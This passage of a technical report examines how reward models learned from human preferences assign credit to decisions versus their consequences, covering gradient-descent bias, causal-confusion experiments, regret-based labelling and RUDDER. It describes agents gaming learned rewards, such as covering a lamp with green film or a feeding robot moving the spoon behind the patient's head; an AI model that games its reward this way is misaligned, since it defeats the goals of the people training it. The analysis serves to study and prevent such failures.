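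Such exceptions can disappear as training goes on. An agent that has learned its task opens the valve in nearly every episode, while the lamp still fails one time in ten. Two of its episodes almost never differ in whether the valve was opened, so comparing them provides almost no information about how much reward opening it should get. As the agent improves, more of its new comparisons are between episodes that can differ only in the lamp.

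### What stays in view longer

When the data don't determine how to split the reward between opening the valve and the lit lamp, the fitting procedure does. Suppose the lamp stays lit for $n$ steps and an open valve always lights it. The model gives a reward of $a$ once for opening the valve and $b$ for every step with a green lamp, so a good episode totals $a + nb$. Fitting the marks requires only that this total be 1.

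The usual fitting procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Start both weights at zero, and let $e$ be the error that remains in a good episode. Raising $a$ a little raises the total by the same amount, while raising $b$ by that much raises the total $n$ times as much. With a small step size $\eta$, the adjustments are therefore

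$$\Delta a = \eta e, \qquad \Delta b = \eta n e .$$

Bad episodes contain neither event, so they change nothing. It follows that $b = na$ throughout the fitting, which stops when $a + n \cdot na = 1$. That gives

$$a = \frac{1}{1+n^2}, \qquad nb = \frac{n^2}{1+n^2} .$$

The second quantity is the lamp's share of the return, which is 50 per cent if the lamp is lit for one step, 90 per cent for three steps and 99 per cent for ten. The share depends on $n^2$ because the lamp's weight grows $n$ times as fast as the valve's and is then added to the return at each of the $n$ lit steps. The same ratio holds for comparisons, since two episodes either don't differ or differ by one opening and $n$ lit steps.

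This is a special case of the standard result that, among all the weights that fit the data exactly, gradient descent finds those with the smallest sum of squares. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) explains that gradient descent starting from zero can only add up multiples of the examples, and only one exact solution has that form. According to *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), the result holds for a linear model with more weights than independent examples, trained with a small enough step size and started at zero or at some other combination of the examples. The starting point matters because a model that began with 1 on the valve and 0 on the lamp would already fit the data and never change.

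The result is only a guide for real reward models, which are neural networks. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks of one or two ReLU units, a common type whose output is never negative. On random data with very many dimensions, gradient descent ended close to the smallest solution but not on it. They also cite a proof that no such rule holds in the worst case. The optimiser matters too. Adam, a popular one, divides each weight's adjustments by their usual size, so both weights would grow equally fast and the lamp's share would be $n/(1+n)$, or 91 per cent for ten steps.

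The same calculation favours whichever feature lasts longer, whether it is a cause or a consequence. If the handle of the open valve stayed in view for nine steps and the lamp lit up only for the last one, the handle would get 99 per cent of the credit. But an action is over in one step, and its results often last, so in practice the results will usually have the advantage.

### What the model never receives

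A reward model must give the same total reward to any two episodes in which it receives the same inputs. Suppose it receives only the current observation, and the observation at step 1 doesn't show whether the agent opened the valve or skipped it. The model then can't distinguish the two actions until the lamp appears, so it can only reward the lamp. With the lamp that is right 95 per cent of the time, water flowed in 96 per cent of green episodes and 6 per cent of dark ones. The model therefore assigns 0.90 to a green lamp, compared with 0.76 when it could also reward opening the valve.

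Better labels wouldn't help such a model. Even if the person ignored the lamp and marked only whether the agent had opened the valve, the model would still assign a reward of 0.64 to a green lamp, because the lamp is its only evidence of whether the valve was opened.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows this limit in a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. When the reward model received everything that the preferences depended on, the trained robot succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts. When the state of the food was hidden from the reward model, success fell to 4 per cent, and the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same restricted view succeeded 99 per cent of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the missing information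 harmed the reward model much more than the agent. The reward model had put extra weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, which was still among its inputs, and on some joint movements that had nothing to do with the task.

### What undoes these effects

The consequence screens off the decision only if the label depends on the decision solely through the consequence. This condition fails when a person judges the decision itself, or when a model has to predict the judgement from the early part of an episode, before the lamp comes on.

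Where cause and consequence always occur together, more episodes of the same kind can't distinguish them. That information has to come from episodes in which one occurs without the other, or from the person. Hwang and colleagues, for example, add written reasons to comparisons. Their method turns a reason into a direction in the model's internal representation and splits each trajectory's reward into a part along that direction and a remainder. The fit then has to explain the person's choice mainly by the part along that direction. If the person knows the real reason for their choice, writing "because it opened the valve" would lead the fit to credit opening the valve, which more marks can't do.

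Exceptions also undo the effect of persistence, but slowly. Suppose the labels follow the valve exactly, the lamp stays lit for ten steps, and the link between valve and lamp is as unreliable as in the original example. The best fit now assigns a reward of 1 to the valve and 0 to the lamp. But the slowest part of the error takes about 420 times as long to shrink as the fastest part, compared with 13 times if the lamp is lit for only one step. Once the fast part is gone, the model still assigns about 0.8 to the lamp and less than 0.01 to the valve. Engineers who stopped training there would have a model that rewards the lamp, although the labels depend only on the valve. They could avoid this by giving the model a single signal when the lamp changes, instead of ten steps of green light.

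The limit on inputs is the easiest to remove, by giving the model a memory or a fuller state. This makes it possible for the model to reward the decision, but doesn't make it likely. If the label depends on the lamp, a model that remembers the valve perfectly will still reward the lamp.

### Accurate models, bad agents

Tien and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence that a reward model can predict preferences very well and still reward the wrong thing, although the experiments were not designed to separate decisions from their results. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. A program compared pairs of trajectories by their true reward. The results below are for 52,326 comparisons per task.

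| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues ruled out poor training as the cause of the agents' failures by scoring both agents with the learned reward. In Reacher the failed agent scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4, so the failed agent had succeeded in optimising the learned reward. It folded its arm and spun, reaching speeds far beyond any in the training data, where fast joints went with slightly higher reward. In the feeding task the model had learned to reward the signed difference between spoon and mouth, because nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front. Moving the spoon behind the patient's head therefore scored better than feeding the patient.

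This is a case of missing identification, although the correlation was weak. It was still enough to cause problems because the agent could push the feature to extremes. When Tien and colleagues removed the features that had no effect on the true reward, performance in Reacher improved drastically. Errors in the preferences made things worse. Test accuracy didn't reveal the problem, as some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy produced worse agents than models with 98.5 per cent.

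The itch task is the most relevant to persistence. Whether a scratch counts depends on the position of the contact, the previous contact and the force. The model received all three but failed to combine them, even with more data and a larger network. Tien and colleagues suspect that it learned simpler correlations "that occur consistently over the course of the trajectory". Performance rose sharply when they added a single feature that indicated a successful scratch. That feature is a visible consequence, and in this task it was right to reward it.

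*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests a case closer to the lamp. An agent crosses a grid to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water is a sign of success, although stopping anywhere would produce it. With standard preference learning, some but not all of the five repeats of each experiment ended with a reward for the wrong goal. On a grid with lava, the average true return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. A method that chose more informative comparisons raised the average to 17.7 and cut the deviation to 2.0. Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence for their method "not particularly strong". The spread between repeats still suggests that the data didn't determine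 which reward was learned, and that the result depended on chance in the fitting.

Chen and colleagues included a variant of the task in which obstacles sometimes stopped the agent away from the goal, because such stops might teach the model that calm water isn't the goal. The standard method still averaged only 7.2, compared with 11.8 for their method, so a few exceptions in the data may not be enough to teach this.

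### Does more data help?

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that appears to contradict the argument from screening off. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They assume that the model scores an answer by a weighted sum of features and that the scores stay close together. People's preferences depend only on the causal features, and the rest are spurious. The researchers prove that even with unlimited data the fit will "generically" give spurious features some weight. This can happen because a spurious feature is more common in preferred answers, or because it correlates with a causal feature and picks up some of its weight.

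But screening off implies a weight of zero for any feature that adds nothing to the prediction. The word "generically" reconciles the two results, because it sets aside the case in which the two routes cancel out. Write $\mu$ for the average difference in features between the preferred answer and the other one, $\Sigma$ for the average product of those differences, $\theta$ for the weights that the fit adds, and $\beta$ for a constant of the method. Their condition for the best fit is

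$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu .$$

If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with true weights $w$, and the differences are small, then $\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma w$ and so $\theta = w/\beta$. A spurious feature has a true weight of zero, so its fitted weight is also zero. The two routes therefore cancel exactly when the model has the right form for the labels. If the fitted weight stays nonzero even with unlimited data, the spurious feature still improves the prediction, either because it carries information that the causal features lack or because the model can't represent the real rule.

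Both are common enough for the theorem to matter. In an experiment with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues reversed the correlations after training, and accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, worse than guessing. Accuracy stayed there as they raised the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 128,000.

Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equal value that differ in spurious features, and to pick the winner at random. For someone who wants water, a useful tie would be two episodes in which water flowed, one with a green lamp and one with a broken bulb. If the model rewards the lamp, it predicts the random choices less well, so fitting reduces that reward. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, the network's accuracy under reversed correlations rose to about 70 per cent. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, later found that the most useful ties are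 mostly those that the model scores very unequally. In a task where a language model recommends hotels, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1 per cent accuracy under reversed correlations, against 74.6 per cent for 500 random ones.

Training on ties requires someone who can tell that two episodes are equally good, which for the lamp means someone who can check the pipe. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the 2026 theorem, agrees that if people can only judge how good something looks after careful inspection, ties can't take the model beyond that. They can still make it rely less on how things look at a glance.

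Other work on language models treats spurious features as side attributes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives length and style as examples and requires that the reward not change with them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) explicitly assumes in one of its proofs that no spurious attribute is an effect of a causal one. That assumption may be reasonable for the length of an answer, but it excludes the lamp, which is green because the water flows.

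## Do people judge the decision or the result?

The lamp screens off the valve from people's ratings only if they judge by the lamp. If they rate an episode by whether the agent acted sensibly at step 1, a reward model that fits their ratings well will reward opening the valve instead. The learned reward therefore depends on what people judge and what engineers ask them to judge.

### Instructions for short clips

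Christiano and colleagues told their contractors, for both robots and games, to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and ignore anything they didn't see in it. The instructions for Atari games add: "Don't worry about how the agent got into the situation it is in". Contractors were to ignore, for instance, whether one agent had more lives left. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they had to treat its play as average, but a clip that showed it dying counted as definitely bad.

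These instructions to judge results suit the Bradley-Terry formula, which adds up only the rewards inside each clip. But an Atari clip lasted 1.7 seconds. If a ship flies into a dead end and an enemy shoots it three seconds later, the clip with the mistake shows nothing bad, so the penalty can only fall on the hit. Similarly, a contractor who compared a clip of the agent opening the valve with one of it skipping the valve would call a tie. A tie pulls the two rewards together, so more labels of this kind would only reinforce the model's estimate that opening the valve is worth nothing.

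Telling contractors to ignore how the lamp became green does little harm until the agent can put green film over it. The clip of the agent fetching the film shows nothing good or bad, and a later clip shows a green lamp. A contractor who follows the instructions has to prefer the clip with the green lamp.

But the instructions weren't only about results. Each task came with a short guide, and the guide for a robot called Ant put standing upright ahead of moving fast. Ant learned significantly better from human labels than from labels computed from the true reward, apparently because standing upright is useful guidance for a robot learning to walk. In the game Qbert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame.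 They chose roughly the shortest clips that didn't waste the contractors' time, a criterion unrelated to how long a decision takes to show its result.

### Partial return and regret

People may not judge clips this way when left to themselves. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two accounts of what people do. The usual one is *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside the clip. The alternative is *regret*, which measures how far the agent's actions fell short of the best ones available. Write $V^*(s)$ for the value of state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the return expected from taking action $a$ there and acting as well as possible afterwards. For a clip $\sigma$ of $T$ steps,

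$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t, \qquad \text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t) \big].$$

Each term of the regret is zero for a best action and positive for any other. It is the negative of the advantage, measured against the best action instead of the policy's average action. The regret model uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, with negative regret in place of the total reward.

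Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, it escapes with only a scrape. Partial return ranks the first clip higher because only the scrape has been penalised so far, while regret ranks the second higher.

When chance plays no part, the regret simplifies to

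$$V^*(s_0) - \Big( \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T) \Big),$$

so the person is in effect counting the rewards in the clip plus any improvement in the agent's prospects. Where chance does play a part, this quantity and regret come apart. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, therefore treat it as a third model, with the sign reversed, and call it the *change in expected return*.

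The valve example separates all three. Suppose the person values a green lamp at 1, and chooses between two clips according to each model:

| Clips compared | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 3: opens the valve, or skips it | even | opening, 67% | opening, 67% |
| Steps 8 to 10, valve open in both: green lamp, or dark lamp | green, 73% | even | green, 73% |
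| Whole episode: opens and gets a dark lamp, or skips and gets a green one | skipping, 73% | opening, 67% | skipping, 73% |

Only someone who judges by regret prefers the good decision that had bad luck. Someone who judges by the change in expected return prefers opening the valve if the clip ends before the lamp comes on, but judges by the lamp once they can see whether it comes on.

### What people did

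Knox and colleagues tested their models on people recruited online, who drove a virtual delivery van across a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2. Coins and roadblocks added small gains and losses. People learned these rewards by driving the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

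Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. Its average loss, a measure of error, was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip. The regret model typically gave the choice that people made a probability of 57 per cent, and partial return gave it 54 per cent. The difference is real but small, and neither model predicts single choices well. A second test is more convincing, because among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

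The choice of model also affected the van's driving. Rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons, and with many comparisons both models always led to near-optimal driving. But Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the partial return model. Without them, rewards fitted with that model led to worse driving than moving at random.

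This task involved no chance, so regret and the change in expected return were equal for every clip. The study therefore shows that people look beyond the rewards in the clip, but not whether they were judging the van's decisions or the results they expected from those decisions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added chance to the task, in the form of tunnels that drop the van at a random other tunnel. Entering one is a good gamble far from the destination and a bad one close to it. They asked one group of ten people which path "reflects better decision-making", a second group of ten which path they would "prefer to start with", and a control group of ten which path they preferred. The first wording was meant to elicit judgments based on regret, and the second judgments based on the change in expected return. Neither shifted answers significantly towards its target, although the second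 unexpectedly moved them towards regret. With only ten people in each group, these results leave the question open.

In the version without chance, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people's judgments slightly but significantly towards partial return, while asking about decision-making had no significant effect. Training people to calculate partial return or regret worked much better. Only the training in partial return carried over to an unfamiliar task, perhaps because working out regret had tired people. Even so, untrained people followed regret more closely on that task than trained people followed partial return.

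### What each kind of label can reveal

Knox and colleagues also ask which way of judging would be more useful if engineers could choose. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons covering every possible pair of clips of a given length, judgments based on regret always determine which policies are best, while judgments based on partial return sometimes don't.

In one counterexample, a safe action earns 0 and a gamble is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who judges by partial return and never makes mistakes will prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whatever the prize, so their choices can't show whether to gamble. Someone who judges by regret prefers every clip of the gamble to the safe clip when the prize is 11, even the clips that lost, and prefers the safe clip when the prize is 9.

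Partial return also fails when episodes can end early. Suppose each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but each step then gives +1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the judge knows the best action in every situation. Knox and colleagues accept that people are less able to identify it in fields they know less well. To judge by partial return, people only need to recognise a good result.

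### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most engineers fit their models as though people judged by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret instead. The formulas for partial return and regret both predict a choice by summing a number over the steps of each clip. For partial return that number is the reward, and for regret it is the advantage under the best policy, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. So if people judge by regret, the engineers learn $A^*$ and mistake it for the reward.

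In the valve example, this function gives −0.7 for skipping the valve and 0 for everything else, including both colours of the lamp. So the learned "reward" already depends only on the decision.

This mistake can be useful. In every state, the best action has an advantage of zero and any worse action has a negative one, so an agent that uses $A^*$ as its reward gets the most reward by always taking a best action. The best policies therefore stay the same, and discounting later rewards can't change them, because the agent no longer has to wait for its reward. Potential shaping also produces $A^*$, averaged over random outcomes, when the potential is the value under the best policy. In simulations on 100 small tasks, agents learned faster from an approximate $A^*$, fitted to 100,000 comparisons, than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the standard method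 works so well even though it describes people badly.

They also say it better explains how companies train chatbots. The training usually treats each reply as if nothing followed it. That is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already accounts for the rest of the conversation.

A fitted function only approximates $A^*$, so its highest value in a state may not be exactly zero. If the agent can collect a positive total by going round a loop, it will loop forever instead of finishing. If every loop has a negative total, it will hurry to end the episode even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared using the function as a reward with simply taking the action it scores highest. The results differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and whether the best loop's total was positive or negative correctly predicted which method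 would do better in 73 of those 75. Adding steps after the end of an episode, with a reward fixed at zero, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

An advantage also depends on the environment in which people judged it. If a plumber reroutes the pipe so that water flows only when the valve is shut, an agent trained on $A^*$ still loses 0.7 for leaving it shut. An agent rewarded for water could learn to leave it shut. Knox and colleagues give this kind of change as one reason to still want a true reward.

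### Beliefs about what happens next

Someone who judges a decision also has to predict what will follow it, and they can be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, build this into a model in which people add up the rewards in a clip and the value they anticipate from its last state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model and writes the worth of a clip as

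$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T).$$

A person who wants water but wrongly believes that the valve leads to a drain will prefer clips in which the agent skips the valve. Marklund and Van Roy show that one can still infer a person's goals from such choices, whatever the person believes, but only with a method that accounts for beliefs. Fitting a reward the standard way would produce one that favors skipping the valve.

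People can also be wrong about the agent. The regret model assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff, which is the best route for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. In the paper's experiment, people watched a video of a simulated car either driving well or crashing, then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. Those who had seen the crashes chose caution more often (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video beforehand.

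### Outcome bias

Even people who try to judge a decision on its merits let the result influence them. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988, using 20 students in their first experiment. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of that experiment with 692 people. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8 per cent of patients. Either he or his physician decided to go ahead. Half the participants read that the operation succeeded and half that it failed, and all rated the decision from −3 to 3.

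The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, although the decision and the odds were identical. If people rated the episodes with open valves this way, a least-squares fit would assign 1.1 points to the green lamp, even though each episode contained the same good decision.

Most participants thought the result should count, so by their own standards they weren't making a mistake. But the 44 people who said it should not count also showed the bias (1.71 against 0.96). That is a small group, and the study used only one story.

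Participants knew the odds, so they could learn nothing more from the result about whether the decision was wise. People who label clips often don't know the odds, and for them a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision. The bias may also be weaker when labellers compare two clips. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* notes that the effect shrinks when the same person judges both outcomes. But two clips rarely show the same decision with different luck, so labellers have little chance to notice that they are being inconsistent.

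### Feedback that arrives late

When people give feedback while the agent is acting, their reaction time adds a further delay. In TAMER, a system Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented in 2009, a person watches an agent and presses buttons to praise or criticise it. The agent may take several more steps before the person presses, so TAMER spreads each press over the recent steps, weighting each step by how likely the person was to be reacting to it, given how long people usually take to respond. TAMER learns to predict the feedback and chooses the action with the best predicted feedback, which treats the feedback much like an advantage. Christiano and colleagues point out that the TAMER work considered much simpler tasks than theirs.

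This corrects for the person's reaction time but not for the time between the valve and the lamp. If the person praises the agent as it opens the valve, most of the credit goes to steps near step 1. If they wait for the green lamp, most of it goes to the last few steps, where the agent's actions made no difference.

### Asking for the reason

Engineers could avoid some of this guesswork by asking people why they chose as they did, as in the method of Hwang and colleagues, which is called ReCouPLe. A language model turns the description of the task into a vector $\tau$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. The reward model turns the trajectory into a vector $\phi$, and the reward is the product $\phi^\top \tau$. ReCouPLe then splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

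$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel .$$

The method fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the reward from $\phi_\parallel$ alone. In the stricter of its two versions, it also penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the reward from $\phi_\perp$. A third term keeps $\phi_\parallel$ from accounting for the whole reward.

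In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. A standard reward model chose correctly in 98 per cent of new comparisons, but in only 54 per cent once the colours were swapped. The stricter version of ReCouPLe, trained on this task and a similar one, reached 82 per cent after the swap, and 78 per cent when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. With camera images, the standard model fell to 17 per cent after the swap, which means it relied mostly on colour, while ReCouPLe scored 71 per cent, or 96 per cent when trained on four tasks. In the two-task test without images, removing the penalty on the remainder cut average accuracy across the tasks after the swap from 87 to 73 per cent. When the arm had to pull the larger cube, ReCouPLe did worse than a model trained on the same four tasks without reasons, scoring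 86 per cent against 91 per cent.

A program supplied all of these reasons, and for the cubes it always gave the right one, "the cube is larger". The tests also cover only which feature matters, not when. Hwang and colleagues describe an earlier method by Holk and colleagues that comes closer to showing when a feature matters, because it uses people's written prompts to pick out the parts of a trajectory where a relevant feature appears.

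Reasons given by real people may be less reliable. Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants to explain their ratings, and only about one in six mentioned the result of the operation, although it changed the average rating by more than a point. If people who label clips do the same, they will write that the agent was right to open the valve, even when the green lamp partly persuaded them. ReCouPLe would then credit the valve, as an engineer who wants good decisions would hope, but the fit would not show that the lamp had influenced the judgement.

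## How do return decomposition methods move reward back to the decision?

Besides improving the judgements, engineers can move reward to the decision by keeping each score the same and changing how they divide it among the steps. The best-known method of this kind, RUDDER ("return decomposition for delayed rewards"), trains a network to predict the final return at each step from the episode so far. It then rewards each step by how much the prediction changed.

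### Rewarding a change in the forecast

Arjona-Medina and colleagues start from finished episodes with known returns. An LSTM reads each episode one step at a time and forecasts its return after every step. Training pulls all of these forecasts towards the return that the episode ended with, so the forecast after step 1 learns directly from the outcome at step 10. If $g_t$ is the forecast after step $t$, the reward for that step is

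$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1} .$$

In the valve example, the best forecasts are the values from the first section. The forecast starts at 0.55, then rises to 0.9 if the agent opens the valve or falls to 0.2 if the agent skips it. It doesn't change again until the lamp moves it to 1 or 0, so steps 2 to 9 get no reward.

| Episode | Share of episodes | Starting forecast | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 10 | Sum |
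|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened, green | 45% | 0.55 | +0.35 | +0.1 | 1 |
| opened, dark | 5% | 0.55 | +0.35 | −0.9 | 0 |
| skipped, green | 10% | 0.55 | −0.35 | +0.8 | 1 |
| skipped, dark | 40% | 0.55 | −0.35 | −0.2 | 0 |

The sum equals the outcome because every forecast except the last is added once and subtracted once. The starting forecast is the same in every episode, so it doesn't affect which action is better.

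The rewards at step 10 average zero after either action, so the whole average difference between opening and skipping, 0.7, arrives at step 1.

Temporal-difference learning arrives at the same numbers, as the first section showed, but it takes many updates to carry what the agent learns from the lamp back from step 10 to step 1. RUDDER's network learns the early forecasts directly from the outcome, and the agent then receives the difference between consecutive forecasts as an immediate reward.

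The method also works for judgements that aren't sums over steps. For the person who marks an episode good only if the agent opened the valve and the lamp went green, the starting forecast is 0.45. The reward is 0.45 for opening the valve and −0.45 for skipping it. If the agent opened the valve, the reward at the lamp step is 0.1 for green and −0.9 otherwise, as before. If the agent skipped it, the reward at that step is 0 whatever the lamp's colour. The method can represent this rule because the forecast depends on everything that has happened so far.

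### Why the lamp no longer hides the valve

The lamp screens off the valve only in a prediction that uses both. After step 1, the lamp hasn't come on yet, so the valve is the only useful information for the forecast. By step 10, the network can use the lamp and may ignore the valve completely. This does no harm, because the method has already assigned the valve's reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call the screening-off problem "explaining away". Part of their remedy is to give the network what changed at each step instead of the full state. If the state at step 10 no longer contains a record of the past, the network has to keep its own record of the valve. For this, they assume that the changes are statistically independent of one another.

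In the valve example that assumption fails, because the lamp turning green is a change that depends on the valve. A network that had to get only the last forecast right could ignore the valve, hold its forecast at 0.55 for nine steps, and then reward the green lamp with 0.45 or penalise the dark one with 0.55. Requiring the network to forecast well at every step prevents this. In the Atari experiments, the training loss includes the average error of the forecasts along the way, weighted a tenth as much as the error in the last one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain that this pushes the network to store important events as early as possible, even if later states show them again.

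Using an LSTM also matters because a network without memory recomputes its forecast from scratch at every step, and each small error produces a small false reward. An LSTM changes its forecast mainly when it stores something new, so an uneventful step tends to receive no reward.

### What the theorems guarantee

Redistributing reward leaves the best policies unchanged if every trajectory keeps its total reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this *strict* return-equivalence, and use *return-equivalence* alone for the weaker condition that every policy keeps its average return. Because the network that predicts returns is imperfect, they meet the strict condition by adding a reward at the end of the episode, equal to the actual return minus the rewards already given. A bad prediction therefore can't change which policies are best, although it can fail to help learning.

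They also define an optimal redistribution as one that leaves no expected reward for later: at every step, whatever the agent has just done, the rewards still to come average zero. They prove that a redistribution has this property exactly when the expected reward for each step is the change in the action's value,

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) ,$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. The agent can then compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards, and the advantages come out the same as in the original problem. In exchange, the reward for a step depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. A green lamp earns 0.1 or 0.8 depending on the valve.

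A redistribution is optimal for only one policy. If the agent comes to open the valve in 90 per cent of episodes, the starting forecast rises to 0.83, opening earns 0.07 and skipping loses 0.63. The gap between opening and skipping is still 0.7, but the network's forecasts have to be updated as the policy changes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say it is difficult to prove that the whole procedure reaches an optimal policy, because it could settle on a worse one.

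These guarantees address reward that comes at the wrong time, but not reward for the wrong thing, because they preserve the total reward whether or not it is right. Suppose the agent skips the valve and puts green film over the lamp at step 5. Once the training data include such episodes, the forecast jumps from 0.2 to 1 at that step, and the agent immediately gets a reward of 0.8 for using the film. RUDDER would then teach this behavior faster than a reward for the lamp would.

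The final correction also needs the actual return for every episode. A game provides this return, but a reward model is meant to replace people who can't score every episode. For an unscored episode, the network can only divide up its own final forecast, so the total is only as accurate as that forecast.

### RUDDER in practice

The clearest test is an artificial task called Trace-Back, in which an agent moves around a grid and only its first two moves affect the reward. Going up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and +150 at the end. Any other first two moves give +50 immediately and nothing later. The state records the delayed reward, so a network could predict the return from later states without crediting the two moves that caused it. The table shows how many episodes each method needed to solve the task, averaged over 100 trials.

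| Method | Delay of 6 steps | Delay of 10 steps | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 996 | 1,186 | 1,049 |
| Best of the shaping methods | 4,036 | 10,982 | 35,852 |
| Q(λ), a temporal-difference method | 14,720 | 44,017 | 186,874 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly depends on the delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe its advantage as exponential, but the times for Q(λ) in this table grow roughly with the square of the delay. The advantage is still very large at 20 steps. However, the task suits RUDDER because the return depends on one short pattern at the start and the agent's later moves have no effect.

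Atari games are a harder test. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with and without RUDDER on 52 games. The final score was higher with RUDDER in 29 games and with PPO alone in 23. They then picked out four games with long delays, where RUDDER did much better. The table shows those four games and three of the games in which RUDDER did worse.

| Game | Final score, PPO alone | Final score, with RUDDER |
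|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Qbert | 28,763 | 16,631 |
| Double Dunk | −0.3 | −5.1 |

Each score is an average over three runs. Bowling gives points only at the end of a turn, which lasts more than 200 frames. A plot of one turn shows RUDDER rewarding the actions that steer the ball towards the pins, and then the moment when the pins fall. In Seaquest, it rewarded surfacing for oxygen, which earns no points by itself. Steering the ball and surfacing are decisions in the sense of this report, and these examples are better evidence than the scores that RUDDER assigned reward correctly.

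Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute most of the method's failures to the LSTM. In Hero it produced false rewards, in Qbert it overfitted to the first levels, and in Double Dunk it failed because of explaining away. So the screening-off problem can return even in a method designed to avoid it. In these games the network received the current frame as well as the changes between frames, which gave it another way to predict the result from a later state.

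### Fitting rewards to a finished episode

Other methods fit per-step rewards to the return, which is the total reward of a finished episode. Most assume, as Efroni and colleagues do, that the return is roughly a sum of hidden rewards. This assumption suits a task such as running as far as possible, where every step adds some distance.

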